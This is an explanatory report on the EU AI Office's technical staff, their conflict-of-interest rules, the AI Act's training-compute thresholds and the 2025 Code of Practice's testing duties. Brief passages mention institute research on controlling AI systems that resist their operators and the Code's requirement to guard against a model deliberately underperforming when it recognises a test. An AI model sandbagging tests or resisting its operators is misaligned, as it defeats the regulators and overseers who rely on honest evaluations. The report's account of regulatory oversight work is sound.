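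Meanwhile, the operations officer searches the notes of earlier contacts. In a call that spring, one of the company's engineers mentioned that an outside firm was testing a version without safeguards, but the report contains no such test. She also notices that the company replaced the version covered in the report three weeks ago. She passes both points to the team, sets a date for the reply and arranges a meeting with the people who ran the test as well as the company's policy staff.

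The company sends the outside firm's results. Without refusals the model solved 14 of the 60 exercises, or 23%, and the new version solved 15. The engineer accepts that the model is weak at these tasks, but the exercises are still weak evidence about professional attackers. The company narrows the sentence to cover only beginners, and the team closes the question. The engineer has run no tests, and nobody outside the Office and the company hears about the exchange.

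It would have taken more work if the company had not signed the Code of Practice. In an August 2025 interview, CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), Sioli compared the Code to a checklist that makes compliance simpler to verify. She said companies that choose another route can expect more questions, and her staff will have more information to process. A checklist has limits, though. The invented company had run its tests, so it would have passed an item such as "has tested for help with cyberattacks", but someone still had to read the logs.

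### What staff have said about the job

Technical staff at the AI Office have published very little about their work. None of them seems to have said how much of their week they spend on testing, reading, drafting or meetings. This is not very surprising, since EU staff are not allowed to disclose unpublished information from their work, and the Office could not enforce the rules on models until August 2026.

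The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* briefly describes the work of Luca Massarelli, a technology specialist on secondment to the Office. He came from academic research and national cyber defence, works mainly on cybersecurity and resilience, and sees his role as connecting technical work with policy design. Another technology specialist, Lauro Langosco, gave a presentation at a San Francisco event described in *Brussels to the Bay*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Both sources show staff explaining their work to outsiders, which is part of the job but a smaller part than speaker pages make it seem.

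A fuller account comes from Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who wrote *Reflections on AISI* when he was about to leave. At first, about 80% of his technical advice concerned safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough), and 20% ranged more widely, from statistics to forecasts of AI progress. Over time the proportions reversed. In his first few days, he was asked to help get the technical details right in the Seoul commitments, a set of safety pledges. Some of his favourite meetings brought together specialists in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service.

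Irving's percentages describe his advice rather than his working hours, and he was a research director, so a new technology specialist in Brussels can't expect the same week. But specialists at the AI Office seem likely to drift from one subject to many too, because an organisation with two people who understand a subject will ask them about everything close to it.

### How it differs from research and policy advice

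Research at a safety institute can look almost identical to regulatory work for days at a time. Both involve writing test tasks, running models and arguing about what the scores mean. Sioli told CSIS that the institutes and the AI Office exchange methods and run joint tests, for example on how models behave in different languages.

The institute's researchers have more freedom to choose their questions than a regulator's engineer does. Irving explains that where companies already have defences, such as those against misuse for biological weapons, the institute can concentrate on breaking them. When it began its work on controlling AI systems that might resist their operators, no company had such defences, so its researchers simulated some and attacked those. A regulator's engineer starts from a legal duty and what a particular company did about it, and she can't drop a case because it no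 longer interests her.

Suppose an engineer in the AI Safety unit spends four months building a new benchmark for cyberattacks. This is harder to classify, because a colleague at an institute could spend four months doing the same work. If she builds the benchmark so that the Commission can use it to judge whether providers comply, she is doing regulatory work, even before anyone opens a case. She will probably also build it differently, because it may have to withstand challenges from a provider with every reason to find flaws, while a researcher can publish an interesting benchmark with known flaws and improve it next year. If the Office only wants the benchmark for a scientific paper, the work is research, regardless of who pays for it.

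Policy advice concerns what the rules or the government's plans should be. The people who give it may well also help apply existing rules. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* page lists drafting legislation and informing member states about AI progress as part of the safety unit's work. An engineer who tells national officials how quickly models are improving is giving policy advice, which affects companies only if somebody acts on it. She is helping to apply an existing rule when she tells a case team that a provider's test was inadequate.

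Job titles aren't enough to show what staff do from day to day. Eoghan O'Neill, a senior policy officer, helps implement the AI Act and also works on a strategy to help European industry use AI, according to South Summit's *Eoghan O'Neill* page. He previously worked on enforcing the EU's laws on digital markets and digital services.

### Arriving and leaving

The Commission does not appear to have published a turnover rate for the AI Office's technical staff, so the evidence is again a handful of individual moves. Some arrivals have done well. Friederike Grosse-Holz, a biologist by background who came from the British institute, now has the title Lead of AI Safety, according to her CPDP conference profile (*Friederike Grosse-Holz*). But at least two people left the Office for the British institute in 2025, and that December Bertuzzi reported that another recent departure would further change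 the Office's leadership.

The six-year limit on contracts means more staff will have to leave. New staff also serve nine months' probation, according to the European Commission's 2025 notice. The first contract lasts a year, so a recruit who passes has about three months left before needing a renewal. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, has linked the growing use of contract staff to cuts in permanent posts that the member states imposed, and believes the workforce has become more mobile as a result.

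Many staff who leave will presumably want to work on AI, and their skills are most in demand at the companies they supervised. EU staff rules address this at several points.

Staff must not handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29.6.2018 on outside activities and assignments* (2018), an engineer who joins from an AI company does not normally need permission to keep her shares in it, but she should not work on that company's file. The case is less clear if she has sold the shares but several close friends still work there.

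The 2018 decision also requires permission for most outside work and caps the income from it at €10,000 a year after tax. Royalties from publications and intellectual property don't count towards the cap. Staff may not use unpublished information from their job in an outside project, which could rule out some of the research an engineer would most like to do. However, technical staff should normally be given permission for an outside activity if their department needs them to keep up their professional skills.

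Former staff must tell the Commission about any job, paid or unpaid, that they intend to take within two years of leaving. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Information regarding occupational activities of former senior officials* (2025) confirms that this applies to contract agents too. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service, the Commission may forbid it or attach conditions. Former senior officials are also, in principle, banned from lobbying their old institution for twelve months, according to a text that IEU Monitoring reprinted. An ordinary technology specialist isn't senior enough for that ban to apply. Seconded national experts come under a separate 2008 decision.

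### How the rules worked in a competition case

No public case shows how the Commission applies these rules to an AI engineer, but one from its competition department is well documented. *From Brussels to Microsoft* (Armangau, 2025) reported that the European Ombudsman began examining a former senior antitrust official's move to Microsoft in February 2025. The Ombudsman's November 2025 *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns* omits the names but appears to concern the same move.

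The official had spent more than 20 years in the department. Before leaving in January 2022 for a law firm, he declared a possible conflict, and the department took him off the cases that involved the firm. The Commission allowed the move on conditions. He could not work, directly or indirectly, on any case he had been responsible for or any directly related case, and the Commission gave him a list.

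He joined the company in July 2024, after the two-year notice period ended, but the ban on his old cases has no end date. That November he asked whether he could work on a case not on the list. The Commission examined it and said no. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and called the Commission's approach robust.

This is fairly reassuring, although the system relied on the official asking. It would also be harder to use at the AI Office. Competition cases have names and numbers, so the Commission can list them, but a technology specialist might spend three years in informal dialogues with five providers without anyone opening a case. She would leave knowing where each company's tests were weak and, perhaps more valuably, which explanations the Office tends to accept, none of which would appear in a list of cases. Her duty of confidentiality covers unpublished information, but nobody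 can easily tell whether she is relying on a company's secrets or her own experience.

The Commission could forbid her to work for any provider of an advanced model, but it would be more sensible to keep her away from her new employer's dealings with the AI Office for a year or two and let her do other technical work for the company. The Ombudsman notes that restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, because people have a right to work in an occupation they choose. Few companies provide advanced models, so for somebody who specialises in testing them a complete ban would come close to a ban on the profession. It would also put off good applicants.

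So far the public arguments about conflicts of interest in AI policy have mostly concerned prominent advisers. Transparency International EU and three other groups objected to the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe as special envoy for industrial AI, partly because he chaired the supervisory board of Siemens. In early June 2026 the Commission said that he would suspend his role on several boards, including Google Cloud's, during his term (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place*, 2026). The EU Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). In Britain, Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, joined Anthropic, then gave up the chair of ARIA, a public research agency. Members of parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared the conflict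 (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026). Neither man's job was to enforce rules on AI companies, but both episodes suggest how people would react if an AI Office engineer moved straight to a company she had been investigating.

### Industry experience and independence

The argument for hiring from industry is mostly practical. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that designing good rules takes people who "understand the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". In the invented example, an engineer who had run such tests at a company would check early on how refusals were counted, while someone who had only read about testing might accept the figure of 11 out of 60.

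However, even the appearance of a conflict of interest can do damage. When the European Ombudsman (2025) opened an inquiry into staff moves at EU agencies, the concern was that officials can undermine public trust if they are seen as pursuing private interests. A company facing a fine could also use an engineer's past against the Commission, especially if she had come from a competitor.

Recusal, meaning that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the case, deals fairly well with loyalty to a former employer. But a small office with two specialists in a subject loses half its expertise when one has to step aside. Hopes of a future job are harder to deal with, because an engineer may go easy on a company she has never worked for without admitting to herself why.

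A third risk is that recruits from industry bring its assumptions with them, even if they have no private interest at stake. Irving, for example, believed when he left DeepMind that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders", among other things. He thinks safety teams at companies tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly out of groupthink. If he is right, a recruit could follow every rule on conflicts of interest and still assume that the companies' usual way of testing is the only sensible one.

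Mixing backgrounds on case teams might fix this, but stricter employment rules would not. A team with a former company engineer, a biologist and someone from national cyber defence is less likely to share one set of assumptions. The AI Office has recruited people from all of these backgrounds, but it may not have enough of them to staff every case this way.

### Whether to take the job

The best reason for a technical person to work at the AI Office is that the Commission can compel companies to act. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) lists this as a reason to apply, along with the chance to influence how other countries test models. An engineer there also sees reports from several competing companies, which nobody working at one of them can do.

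The influence may also reach beyond Europe. Risto Uuk told Transformer that leading developers had shown interest in using the Code of Practice as a baseline worldwide. If they do, a specialist in Brussels who persuades a company to improve a test may also improve it for the company's customers outside Europe.

An engineer who could live on a regulator's low salary might still turn down the job for fear of losing her skills. Models change within months, and someone who spends two years reading other people's test reports may no longer be able to build a good test herself. Irving, who is enthusiastic about government work, says that research needing full access to the most advanced models is still easiest inside a company. At the AI Office, the engineer would need permission for most outside projects, would often be unable to talk about her best work, and would have to leave after six years.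 The Commission could also decide not to act on her findings for reasons unrelated to their quality.

An institute or a company is probably a better choice for someone who mainly wants to do research. The AI Office makes more sense for someone who enjoys finding flaws in other people's tests and doesn't need public credit for it. She should still ask at the interview how often the Commission expects to use its formal powers. If it expects to use them rarely, she would be giving up the research freedom of an institute for little in return.

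## Turning a measurement into a legal threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company can't easily apply that definition to a model it is still training, because it would have to compare unfinished work with its rivals' products on tests that nobody has agreed on. If it waited until after release, it would be too late to assess the risks first. The Act therefore also sets a legal threshold for a number that a company can work out in advance, and the company's duties change once its model passes that threshold.

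The measurement is training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Passing a compute threshold only obliges the provider to do the testing and risk assessment that might show whether its model is dangerous. The threshold is easy to confuse with a safety limit, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, but a model just above or just below it may be either harmless or dangerous.

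### Why compute

Parliament and the Council wrote the threshold for systemic risk into the Act, but Commission staff had to choose the lower threshold that decides which models are general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the choice. Staff thought it was not feasible to list every task that such a model must be able to perform, and they wanted a condition that many companies could check easily. They chose compute, which combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one for now, and said it might take benchmarks into account later. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

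Some of the technical advice came through the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. From September 2024 to June 2025, it and the AI Office ran a pool of 15 outside experts, and in October 2025 it announced six studies by them (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One of the studies, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), adds practical reasons for using compute. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it against the hardware without seeing the company's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money. A benchmark, by contrast, needs a finished model, and a company could train its model to do badly in order to stay below a threshold.

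### The three lines

The Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The criterion has exceptions because it is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be general-purpose.

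Staff started from a recital in the Act that mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They estimated that training eight widely used models of roughly that size had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it to 10²³ after deciding that several of its original examples, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The threshold therefore depended more on the choice of examples than on the arithmetic. Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack reported that when the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 possible ones.

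The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Under Article 51, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, using evidence such as benchmark results, but it must supply that evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the provider must do anyway.

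A third threshold applies to companies that modify another company's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For a model trained with far more than 10²⁵ FLOP, this fallback threshold is lower than the one based on the actual figure.

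The modifier has to document only its own changes, but if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

### Doing the arithmetic

For some large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

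| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

All three models are above 10²³, so each is probably a general-purpose model, but only the largest comes under the presumption of systemic risk.

A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips for 70 days, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and achieves 40% of the peak. The result is also 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would be consistent with a claim that it trained the largest model in the table. Erben and colleagues recommended requiring providers to report both calculations,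 because a large difference would be a warning sign. The Commission did not adopt this advice and lets providers choose their method, as long as they describe it.

Estimates may be off by up to 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ could be using 1.2 × 10²⁵. But the duty to notify depends on the estimate, so for now the provider only has to keep monitoring its compute.

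The AI Office might never see that estimate. A provider below the threshold doesn't notify anyone, so staff would have to ask for its technical documentation, and providers of open-source models below the threshold are mostly exempt from keeping any. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers. Cloud companies' records would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to them.

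### What counts as training

The 10²⁵ threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, so staff also had to decide what belongs in the total. Their general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10²³ threshold, they count only compute that directly updates the parameters.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
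| Repeated passes over the same data | Yes, every pass |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including data the company discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model from which the company distils this one | No |
| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests and red teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

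Training on a small dataset can take a lot of compute if the data is repeated many times. The developer of one of the Commission's eight examples had only 61 billion tokens but trained on them 164 times, so staff counted about 10 trillion tokens.

Training after release also adds to the total, because the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table would pass 10²⁵ after training on another 8.8 trillion tokens, even if the company never announced a new model.

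The rule on synthetic data (text or other material that an AI model produces) is harder to apply. Suppose the company behind the 70-billion-parameter model wants very good synthetic text, so it uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens and discards nine tenths of them. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but the total is 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and all of them count, including those used for the discarded text. Together with the training, that makes slightly more than 10²⁵.

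If the company published the data, the compute used to generate it would no longer count and the model would drop back below the threshold. The Commission made this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for a company that collects text from the internet without knowing who or what wrote it, but much less for the company that generated the text. To use the exception, though, the company would have to give its competitors the data.

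### Three hard cases

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the 8-billion-parameter model in the table had a teacher that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, none of that compute would count toward the small model's total. The compute used to have the teacher write private training examples would count, but it is usually much smaller. The small model could therefore learn a good deal of dangerous knowledge from its teacher and stay far below the threshold.

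If the teacher's training compute counted, one large model could push dozens of small models it taught past 10²⁵, including some that are not very capable. A company that used a competitor's model as the teacher often wouldn't know how much compute went into it. Excluding the teacher's compute is probably right for a rule that companies must apply themselves, but it means that somebody at the AI Office should test unusually good small models.

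In heavy reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, receives scores and adjusts its parameters. The Commission's general rule appears to cover both the attempts and the adjustments, so the main difficulty is that a modest amount of this training can improve a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on training after the initial phase. If the company behind the 70-billion-parameter model did the same, its total would rise to only 7.9 × 10²⁴. The model might become much better at mathematics and programming without triggering a new legal duty.

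The one-third rule has the same weakness. A fifth of the total training compute is a quarter of the compute used before the modification, so an outside company that turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model in this way would stay below one third. If the Commission noticed the change, it could still treat the company as a provider, because the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

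Many models give better answers if they can work on a problem for longer. The Act covers only computation used for training before deployment, so it doesn't count this extra work. A model has the same training compute whether it gets thirty seconds or a whole day for a hacking exercise.

Another number would not easily close this gap, because the provider can't know before release how long every customer will let the model run. When a provider contests its classification, the Commission strongly advises it to describe the expected tool use and context length (how much material the model can take in at once). Staff can then ask what the model achieves with more time, but only for models that are already above the threshold.

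### A first filter

CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, objected in a 2025 paper that the AI Act began with a technologically neutral approach based on how people use a system, then added thresholds that measure only one thing. Technical evidence supports this criticism. Erben and colleagues report that compute predicts a model's accuracy at guessing the next token quite well, but predicts its average performance across many tasks only weakly and its performance on a particular task unreliably. An AI Office engineer can't infer from 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that a model would help someone attack a power station. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of skill.

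The usual reply is that regulators only need compute to identify which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the most suitable metric at present for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which says the threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can classify other models itself.

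That helps with false alarms, since the provider of a harmless model above the threshold can present its evidence and leave the category, but it helps less with missed models. The notification procedure doesn't alert the AI Office to a capable model below 10²⁵, so the filter works only if staff or members of the Scientific Panel also keep looking at models below the threshold.

Legally, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk regardless of its compute. But its provider has no duty to notify if the model is below the compute threshold, and the Commission still has to specify how to measure those capabilities. In February 2026 an internal Commission note treated the criteria for systemic risk as a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarised a report by MLex.

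Designation is the more practical route. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's extra duties begin when it learns of the decision, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice. The duties then apply from when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may be fined.

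Designation could also take account of how many people use a model. Another Joint Research Centre study proposes this measure, called reach, as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A mediocre model with a hundred million users could then count as a greater systemic risk than a highly capable one with a few thousand. The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025, but it is unclear whether it had used that power by late 2026.

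### Moving the line

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a legal measure that doesn't require Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. Its *General FAQ* says the Commission must do so when technological developments make it necessary.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They wanted it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought that 10²⁵ would include too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also explained why there is no purely technical answer. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because less compute now produces the same capability. But a regulator that can examine only a few models has a reason to raise it, so someone has to decide what the threshold is for before an engineer can recommend a value.

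The experts also had little information. Apart from DeepSeek, the leading developers of reasoning models had not shared details of how they used their compute, so much of the guidance was based on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. According to the study, its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September, and its internal note of February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later it still hadn't committed to a change, although *AI model providers' outdated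 regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the following months.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare the AI Office many of those notifications. The presumption would also no longer apply to the 405-billion-parameter model in the table, and if staff still thought it was dangerous, they would have to make the case for designating it.

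## Turning risk assessment into a code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act only briefly sets out the extra duties of providers of models with systemic risk. For example, it requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" but does not specify how long testers should work or what result should stop a release. The 2025 Code of Practice fills in much of this detail.

### What a code of practice is in law

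A code of practice under the AI Act is a set of commitments that a company may sign, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show that the company meets its legal duties. Those duties come from the Act, so they still apply to a company that refuses to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that such a company must demonstrate compliance by another appropriate method.

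| Document | Who writes it | Who has to follow it | What a company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the AI Act | Parliament and Council | Every company in its scope | It complies with the law |
| Commission guidelines | Commission staff | Nobody, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them | It knows how the Commission reads the law |
| Harmonised standard | European standardisation bodies | Nobody | The law presumes that it complies |
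| Code of practice | Independent experts, in the case of the 2025 Code | Nobody, but signatories promise to | It has a recognised way to show that it complies |

According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Code most resembles a harmonised standard, which a body such as the European Committee for Standardization would write. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code as a possible bridge until such a standard exists.

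In a dispute, if a company has followed a harmonised standard, the regulator has to overcome a presumption that it complied. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) goes too far in saying that signing it creates the same presumption. The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had kept every commitment and still find that it broke the Act. That case would be awkward to bring, because the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

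### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governance inside companies. The Office selected the experts for their knowledge and independence, including having no financial interests, and to balance gender and geography. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the safety and security chapter.

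The drafters worked fast. The AI Office's opening consultation had received 427 submissions by September 2024, and model providers had a workshop on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft came out on 14 November and drew 354 responses. Five weeks later the chairs published the second, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and warned that they might not yet have worked on the passages they had left unchanged. After another 336 responses, the third draft followed in March 2025, about three weeks late. The final version appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the date set in the Act and 23 days before companies' duties began.

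In the second draft, the chairs described the AI Office's part as "organisational support and legal advice". Its staff also wrote questions and answers to accompany the drafts. Separately from the chairs, they worked on a template for summaries of training data and on the guidelines about which models the rules cover, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). This division is reasonable in principle, since outside experts proposed how a company should manage risk and officials explained what the law covers. It is unclear how much technical advice the Office's specialists gave the chairs in private.

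The chairs were not a regulator's technical staff, since the AI Office did not employ them and their text had no official standing until the Commission accepted it. Any specialist who helped the Commission judge whether the finished chapter was adequate met the definition, because that decision affected a whole class of companies. Administrative staff, such as an official who booked rooms for the working groups, did not meet it.

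### The safety and security chapter, step by step

This chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure their most advanced models. The first of its ten commitments is to write a framework, a document describing how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The company then takes each model through the steps below at least once before release.

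The company begins by identifying risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health, privacy or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

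The framework also sets acceptance levels, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". The company defines each tier mainly by what a model can do, and must be able to measure whether a model has reached it. In an invented example, the first tier for cyberattacks might be a model that helps a beginner exploit known software flaws, and the second a model that finds new flaws by itself. The framework describes the safeguards required at each tier and gives the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

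The evaluations come next. The testers need relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need enough time, which under the Code usually means at least 20 working days. Independent outside testers must normally take part too. The company combines the results with other information, such as past incidents and interviews with experts, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

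The company then compares its findings with its tiers. It has to add a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and attackers may find a way round the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable.

If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them and repeat the assessment. It might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, offer the model only to vetted customers, or withhold it. To prevent theft, it must plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. A model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt from the security commitment, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

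The company reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. The report includes the evaluation results, a description of how the testers obtained them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

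The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company may send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. Unlike a licensing system, the Code lets a company release a model on the day its report arrives. If an engineer at the AI Office then finds a serious gap in the report, customers will often already be using the model.

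After release, the company must update the report if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a better one will replace it within a month. It also reviews the framework at least once a year. Serious incidents have separate, much shorter deadlines.

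### How one requirement changed between drafts

Elicitation means trying to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions, more time, useful tools or extra training. Researchers care about it because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Making it a duty was difficult because no tester can prove they have drawn out everything.

The first draft, in November 2024, called for a "best-in-class" level of elicitation and gave some examples of techniques. This is fine as a statement of good research practice, but an official could do little with it because the draft didn't define the class or how to identify the best in it.

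In the second draft, the chairs replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art" and added a test for it. A company would meet the standard if its combination of techniques matched the best-known combination for that model or comparable ones, including techniques the company used internally. For the most severe risks, it would also have to put in roughly as much effort as it did on its leading research projects outside safety. The chairs suggested a target of 75% of the engineering hours spent on those projects, or 33% for lower risks. If engineers spent 4,000 hours getting the most out of a model for the company's biggest commercial project, the target would be 3,000 hours for doing the same in tests for the most severe risks.

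Hours are a poor measure of a test, though they are easy to count. A skilled engineer may elicit more in a week than an inexperienced team in a month, and a company could reach the target by recording ordinary debugging as elicitation. By the third draft, the chairs had dropped every numerical target in the Code, told readers not to expect any in the final version, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

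In the final chapter, the company's testing must match the skills of the attackers in its risk scenarios, and the tools and set-up that users are likely to have. The company must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised a test. Testers need the means to look for refusals and software bugs that make a model seem weaker than it is. The Model Report must then describe how testers elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model is fully elicited.

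An AI Office engineer can check this fairly methodically. She lists what the attacker in the company's scenario could do to the model, then looks in the report for evidence that the testers did the same. If the scenario involves a professional gang that can remove a model's refusals, and the testers used the ordinary chatbot, the company has broken its commitment whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The invented company that counted 22 refusals as failures in its hacking test would have had trouble passing this check. By contrast, according to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which can overstate what the model can do but is much less likely to hide a danger.

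The company also writes the scenario, which is the weak point. If it imagines only unskilled attackers, it can run weak tests to match, so the engineer has to read the scenarios before the scores.

### Elastic terms

The drafters relied heavily on flexible terms. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond "best practice". Best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing those risks. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless the provider can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

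There are good reasons to use flexible wording. In the second draft, the chairs explained that technical risk reduction "has few established solutions that are known to work", and that a fixed list of safeguards could become outdated or even counterproductive. An exact rule for testing a chatbot in 2025 could have been useless for agents that work on their own for a day. Flexible wording also makes it easier for a thousand people to agree on a text, though that is a less principled reason to use it.

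The drawback is that somebody has to decide later what the words mean. Suppose a university group publishes a new method in March that draws out far more hacking skill from models than existing methods do. A company tests its model with an old method in April and releases it in May. To judge whether the company's testing fell below the state of the art, the enforcer must decide how soon a new method counts, whether one paper is enough, and whether the company could realistically have used the method. The decision is harder if the better method is a competitor's secret, because the AI Office may know about it from that competitor's report while the company under investigation can't.

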